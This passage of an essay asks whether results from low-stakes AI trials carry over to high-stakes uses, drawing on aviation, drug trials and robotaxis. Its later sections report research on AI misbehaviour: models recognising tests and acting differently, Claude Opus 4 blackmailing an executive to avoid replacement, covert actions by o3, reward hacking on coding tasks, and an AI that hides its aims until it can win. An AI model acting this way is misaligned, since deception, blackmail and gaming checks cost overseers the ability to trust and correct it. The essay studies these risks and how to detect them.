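Progress up the levels has been slow. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the EU's aviation regulator will at first accept no AI components at levels A or B, and that a joint international standard will initially cover only C and D. They expected the standard in mid-2026. EUROCAE, the European body helping to write it, still lists it as a draft on its *WG-114* page, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The FAA estimated in 2024 that agreed methods for highly critical systems might be possible in three to five years.

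Researchers have begun studying high-stakes systems without waiting for results from low-stakes projects. In July 2026 GE Aerospace completed an FAA-sponsored report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, on a function at the highest assurance level. This is sensible, because studying a critical system on paper endangers nobody and may show what the low-stakes projects should measure.

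Starting with low-stakes projects also depends on rating the stakes correctly. Boeing rated MCAS "major", which corresponds to level C. A regulator that opened level C to a new method could mistakenly allow it on a function like MCAS, believing that failures would do only limited harm.

The FAA has moved much faster with SMART, an AI-supported tool for planning air traffic. It combines about 200 streams of data to predict congestion and suggest changes to schedules and routes. SMART does not breach the roadmap, which does not cover the efficient use of airspace. Still, Aviation Week's *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details* reports that the FAA's plan in June 2026 was gradual, beginning in high-level airspace and expanding as the process was validated.

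SMART went into use around Washington on 21 September and across the country on 10 November, 50 days later. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that lawmakers had asked about a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards for going national, and that the announcement did not address their questions about testing and training. The tool ran in live operations rather than silently alongside existing methods. FAA specialists pass on its recommendations, and managers at each facility decide whether to follow them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart, which limits the damage a bad recommendation could do.

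The FAA credits SMART with helping to reroute 180 flights in those 50 days, saving an average of ten minutes each. Even if none of the 180 went wrong, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1.7%. The FAA may have better evidence, but 24 House Democrats wrote on 24 November that they had seen nothing substantive to prove the agency validated the system before expanding it (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*). Their letter also mentioned a nationwide ground stop three days after the expansion, but the FAA has ruled out SMART as a cause because the tool doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

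## Whether lessons from low-stakes projects carry over

The argument for starting with low-stakes projects assumes that what an organisation learns there also holds for safety-relevant projects. Some lessons carry over better than others. Suppose the company runs the checker on the notes tool for three months and finds that it misses 2% of the errors in summaries. Staff will also have learned how to install the checker and what kinds of mistake it makes. The installation notes should be just as useful for the test writer, and some of the mistakes may recur there. The finding a manager is most likely to quote, the 2% miss rate, is the least likely to carry over.

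### What has to be similar

Before relying on a result from another project, a team should check how closely the two projects match in why the method fails, what inputs it gets, what people could gain from its mistakes, and how the AI systems behave.

| Question | Notes tool | Test writer | Similar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why does the checker fail? | It confuses people who talk over each other | It accepts a deceptive answer that reads well | Perhaps partly |
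| What inputs does it get? | Routine meetings of about an hour | Long transcripts with code, role-play and false leads | No |
| Who gains from its mistakes? | Hardly anyone | A manager with a release date, and perhaps the model under test | No |
| Do the AI systems behave the same way? | Nobody in the meeting is an AI | The model under test may act differently because it recognises the test | Unknown |

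The first row is the most promising. Confusing two speakers is unrelated to writing safety tests, but mistakes in both tasks could come from the same flaw, such as accepting any confident sentence without checking the source. Counting errors would not reveal that flaw, but if staff find it in the notes tool, they have good reason to look for it in the test writer.

Differences between two projects' inputs matter less if the team records which kinds of input cause the errors. Suppose the checker misses 1% of the errors in easy passages and 20% of those in hard ones. In the notes tool, 5% of errors are in hard passages, so the checker misses 1.95% overall. If 80% of the test writer's errors are in hard passages, the same checker will miss 16.2% of them. The team can calculate this in advance, but only for kinds of input that the notes tool also had. If nobody in a routine meeting tries to deceive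 the checker, the team can't use the trial to estimate how often it would miss deception.

The same goes for incentives. A year without a break-in at an empty shed is poor evidence that its lock would protect a jeweller's.

Bad results tend to carry over better than good ones. A checker that can't compare a one-page summary with a recording is unlikely to handle a 200-page transcript. If it can handle the summary, the company still doesn't know whether it can handle the transcript.

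### Drugs that pass early trials

Drug companies have tested drugs in stages for decades and track how many pass each stage. Phase I mainly tests a drug's safety in a small number of people, Phase II tests whether it helps patients, and Phase III repeats that test on a much larger scale. The pass rates below, for 2014 to 2023, come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, and the other figures are calculated from them.

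| Stage | Share that pass | Left from 1,000 drugs | Chance of approval after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47% | 470 | 14% |
| Phase II | 28% | 132 | 51% |
| Phase III | 55% | 72 | 92% |
| Regulator's decision | 92% | 67 | Approved |

A drug that has passed Phase I therefore still has only about a one in seven chance of approval.

Making the first stage harder doesn't seem to have helped the later ones. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, which covers the same 10,954 programmes, reports that the Phase I success rate fell from over 75% in 2006–2008 to below 40%. Companies increasingly use Phase I to look for early signs of benefit as well as safety, and they drop drugs that show no sign of benefit. Success rates in Phases II and III fell too, even though the drugs reaching Phase II had passed a stricter test, perhaps partly because companies had already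 developed the easier drugs.

Drugs designed with AI are a clearer example of limited transfer. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, reports that drugs from AI-focused companies passed Phase I 80% to 90% of the time, well above the industry average, but passed Phase II about 40% of the time, which it describes as normal. AI seems to be good at designing molecules that behave well in the body, which is most of what Phase I tests. Success in Phase II depends on whether acting on the chosen biological target helps the patient, which AI hasn't yet made much easier to predict.

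Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, describes a similar pattern at small companies, with a 75% success rate in Phase I and an ordinary success rate in Phase II. Roland sees this as good news because if AI had merely rushed weak drugs through Phase I, more would have failed in Phase II. Both samples are small.

Results from animals carry over even less reliably. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reviewed 1,257 studies of treatments for acute injuries in small rodents and found that 20% led to human trials. Among 83 drug therapies that reached human trials and had a known outcome, regulators approved only three new drugs for the use tested in the animals.

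None of these percentages is an estimate for AI projects. The stages exist to stop drugs that don't work, so a low approval rate doesn't mean that staging fails. A molecule stays the same from one phase to the next and can't react to being in a trial, whereas a supplier may replace an AI model halfway through. However, engineers can repair software between stages. The drug figures do support the general point that an early stage predicts a later one only as far as both test the same property. The notes tool tests whether the checker can compare a text with its source, but the test writer also needs the checker to recognise deception.

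### Waymo and Cruise

Robotaxis are closer to an ordinary AI project, because the companies change the software as they expand. Waymo starts in a new city with a specialist in the car. It then carries only its employees, then people from a waiting list, and finally anyone with the app. The waiting-list stage lasted about six months in Houston and Dallas, and served more than 100,000 riders in Houston and nearly 150,000 in Dallas.

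Waymo also moves back a stage when something important changes. In July 2026 it was driving a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board, although its other cars had long driven without one. This approach is sensible because the company uses what it has already learned but checks that it still applies.

Waymo's robotaxi service had reached 14 cities by September, Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. In October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in five areas where it already drove without a human at the wheel, Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

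In 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, and in 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, so the figures may not hold elsewhere. The figures are also less informative about deaths. Americans have roughly one road death for every 80 million miles driven, so average drivers would have caused only three or four in 270 million miles.

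A fleet can have a good average safety record and still have a specific fault. After reports that Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses, the company changed the software and said that every affected car had the fix by November 2025. A year later the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after that date, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin school district alone had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing. Waymo kept expanding into new areas in the meantime, so whatever test it used to approve expansion evidently didn't depend on this fault.

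Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, expanded in stages too. It began driverless operations in San Francisco in 2021 and took paying passengers the next year, according to Smart Cities Dive. Its cars sometimes blocked traffic or braked hard unnecessarily, and the federal regulator opened an investigation in December 2022. According to The Robot Report, Cruise at its peak ran in four cities, completed up to 10,000 rides a week and planned to expand to more than a dozen cities in 2024.

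On 2 October 2023 a driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and then pulled over, which is normally the safe thing to do, but she was trapped underneath and it dragged her about 20 feet. The car had no camera underneath. An expert quoted in Popular Science's *GM is killing Cruise robotaxis* called it "something that no one had ever thought of". A few more months at an earlier stage of deployment would probably not have revealed the problem.

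California suspended Cruise's licence that month over safety concerns and claims that Cruise had withheld video of the dragging from regulators (Los Angeles Times, 2023). If those claims are true, regulators lacked evidence they needed to decide whether the deployment should continue. General Motors had wanted Cruise to earn $1 billion a year by 2025 but stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise*.

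A comparison of two companies can't establish that Waymo succeeded because it was patient, since it may also have had better technology or better luck. Robotaxis are also a favourable case for carrying lessons over, because streets in Dallas resemble streets in Houston, witnesses can see a crash, and each mistake hurts a few people at most. The checker's mistakes in the test writer have none of these advantages.

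### The first critical try

Cruise's crash seriously injured one woman, but engineers could study it afterwards. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people won't be able to learn from a failure this way with a sufficiently powerful AI. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the website of MIRI, a research institute he co-founded, he writes that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". Researchers can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand, but if the first system able to kill everyone is misaligned, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

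This is the strongest objection to relying on low-stakes trials, and more careful trials don't answer it. A trial is safe only if the system can't do irreparable harm in it, so no safe trial can show how the system behaves when it can, and having that opportunity may change its behaviour. An AI that wanted to replace its operators would have no reason to try while it expected to lose, and good reason to appear cooperative. Yudkowsky also expects that a rapid gain in ability could break several safeguards at once, before anyone had seen any of them fail.

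Banks face a mild version of this problem. A cashier who has never stolen from a drawer holding £200 may well be honest, but the bank can't tell from that what the same person would do with access to £20 million and a way to leave the country.

A common reply is that raising the stakes gradually is still much safer than a single jump. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a system has a fault with a 50% chance of appearing at each stage, and staff repair it the first time it appears. The fault would cost £1,000 at the first stage, £10,000 at the second, £100,000 at the third and £1 million at the fourth. The expected cost of going through all four stages is £500 + £2,500 + £12,500 + £62,500, or £78,000. If the organisation goes straight to the last stage, the expected cost is £500,000.

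This reply holds only if the fault can appear early, because gradual deployment helps only if the danger also grows gradually. If the fault can appear only when the system is able to do £1 million of damage, the first three stages will be clean whether or not the fault exists, and the expected cost is £500,000 with or without them. Those stages may even do harm, because three clean results make people more confident.

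Developers have some control over how well lessons carry over. They can train models only slightly more capable than the last, give them new powers one at a time, and strengthen outside defences between steps, although nobody knows in advance which step will be critical. They could also limit how much a model's behaviour may change from one version to the next. This works well against random drift but poorly against an AI that is trying to get around the limit, because one small change in the right place could be enough.

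Yudkowsky's conclusion assumes that AI will become far more capable than people and that it will have goals few people would share. Many researchers doubt one or both assumptions, but the point about opportunity doesn't depend on either. The checker never has a chance to let a dangerous model through while working on the notes tool, so a perfect record there doesn't show how it would handle one.

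### Models that recognise tests

There is now a fair amount of evidence that models don't always behave the same way in tests as in real use, which strengthens the objection.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing.

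A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues put Claude Opus 4 in charge of a fictional company's email. The model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers asked the model to first consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. This comparison can't prove that the belief caused the difference, because the runs were grouped by the model's own conclusions rather than at random.

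Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) came closer to showing a cause in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from its users, and its rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But they also found that removing a model's belief that it is being tested makes covert actions more common, so they could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

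Anthropic ran into the same problem before releasing its own models. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, reports that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to recognising tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the evaluation group Apollo Research took a first look at that model in early 2026 and saw no flagrant misconduct. But the model remarked on being tested so often that Apollo didn't expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

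A low-stakes project has the advantage of being real use. The notes tool summarises actual meetings for colleagues, so there is no test for the model to recognise. But a model that can tell a test from real use can probably also tell a meeting about the office car park from one about whether to release an AI, and it could behave differently in each. The company can therefore trust the trial as evidence of how the model handles routine meetings, but not of how it would handle high-stakes ones.

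### Planning to catch errors

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* assumes that developers probably won't get alignment right the first time, so it proposes testing a model, rewinding its training if problems appear, and trying again. Developers would keep monitoring the model after release and retrain it if they saw a serious warning sign. In a small example of this loop, tests on partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 showed that the model was exploiting the scoring of coding tasks instead of solving them, and changes to its training partly fixed this.

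The plan depends on two hypotheses. The first is that the warning signs will stop after a reasonably small number of rounds, and the second is that a model without warning signs is then very likely to be aligned. The second is harder to defend because each round also selects for misaligned models that the checks can't detect.

Having many different checks greatly reduces this problem. Suppose each check misses a dangerous model 30% of the time, and the checks are independent. Two checks would both miss it 9% of the time, while six would all miss it 0.07% of the time. If the developer makes 20 attempts and each produces a dangerous model, the chance that at least one gets through is 85% with two checks but only about 1.4% with six. The essay similarly suggests that a full set of excellent checks might survive thousands of rounds, whereas two or three could fail after a handful.

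The weakest part of that calculation is the assumption that the checks are independent. A model that recognises tests could pass every check that relies on observing its behaviour, so six checks might catch little more than one would. Checks that examine a model's internal workings help because the model would have to hide its intentions there too.

The plan is for AI at roughly the level of a human expert. According to the essay, both hypotheses will probably weaken well above that level, and the hope is that aligned expert-level systems will by then be doing much of the safety research. As a reply to Yudkowsky, the plan therefore assumes that developers can still correct the last systems they need to learn from. That seems reasonable if AI ability grows slowly, but not if it jumps. The essay also says that the plan needs enough time for retraining, which a company in a race may not have.

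### When partial success makes things worse

Suppose the checker works well on the notes tool, and the company then cuts human review of the test writer to save money. If the good result doesn't carry over, the company would have been safer without the trial.

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) describe two versions of this problem in *Safeguarding the safeguards*. The first is a false sense of security, in which decision-makers believe that a system is safer than it is, or that a method that works on today's systems will work on more capable ones. Their example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved alarmingly in early 2023. Existing methods could apparently have reduced this behavior, but Guest et al. think it may have been better that Microsoft didn't use them, because the public learned about the problem without much harm.

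The second version, called the dangerous valley, doesn't require anyone to be mistaken. Suppose a developer would earn £100 million by releasing a model and lose £500 million if it caused a disaster. The developer will release the model if the chance of disaster is below 20%. Society would gain £200 million from the release but lose £10 billion in a disaster, so it should want the release only if the chance is below 2%. If the chance is 30%, the developer keeps the model back and nobody gets hurt. If safety research then cuts the chance to 10%, the developer releases the model, and society faces an expected loss of £1 billion for a gain of £200 million.

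Safety research is still worthwhile, since cutting the chance to 1% would make everyone better off. But this is a reason to have somebody other than the developer decide when the improvement is large enough. Guest and colleagues suggest licensing, and they want developers to remain able to withdraw a system. They also want researchers to say whether they expect a method to keep working as AI becomes more capable. The company could follow that last suggestion by stating on the checker's report that the 2% applies only to meeting summaries.

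### What would raise confidence in transfer

An organisation can get from the notes tool to the test writer through intermediate stages, each of which changes as little as possible. Before each stage, the team should write down what it expects to happen. For the checker, the plan might look like this:

| Stage | What is new | Predicted share of errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting summaries | Real use | 1% to 4% |
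| Summaries of long technical reports | Harder inputs | 8% to 16% |
| Old test-writer transcripts with known answers | Deceptive text | 12% to 24% |
| New transcripts that people also score | Current models and a release date | 12% to 24% |

The predictions show whether the team understands why the checker fails. If the checker misses 40% of the errors in technical reports, the explanation is wrong, and the team should find out why before going further. A miss rate of 1% would also need investigating, because the team may have miscounted the errors. Someone with no understanding who had a one in four chance of guessing each range would get three predictions in a row right about once in 64 attempts.

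Intermediate stages can still miss a fault that only appears under certain conditions, so the team should create those conditions artificially. For example, it could alter old transcripts so that deceptive answers are scored as honest, then see whether the checker flags them. If the checker catches all the faults in a test of 60, the rule of three gives about 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5%, but only for faults like those planted.

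Yudkowsky accepts that provoking problems early would help if researchers could foresee the problems that matter, produce them, and find solutions that still work when the real ones arrive. He doubts that anyone will manage all three for a system smarter than its makers. For the checker, foreseeing the problems is probably the hardest of the three, because the team will plant only the faults it has already thought of.

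In its essay, Anthropic suggests having a separate team that knows every check try to build a misaligned model that passes them all. If the team succeeds, the checks need work, but failure is weaker evidence that the checks are sound, because the team will have tried only a few of the many possible kinds of misaligned model. The company should keep planting faults after launch, mixed in with ordinary work, so that neither the models nor the staff can easily tell which transcripts are tests.
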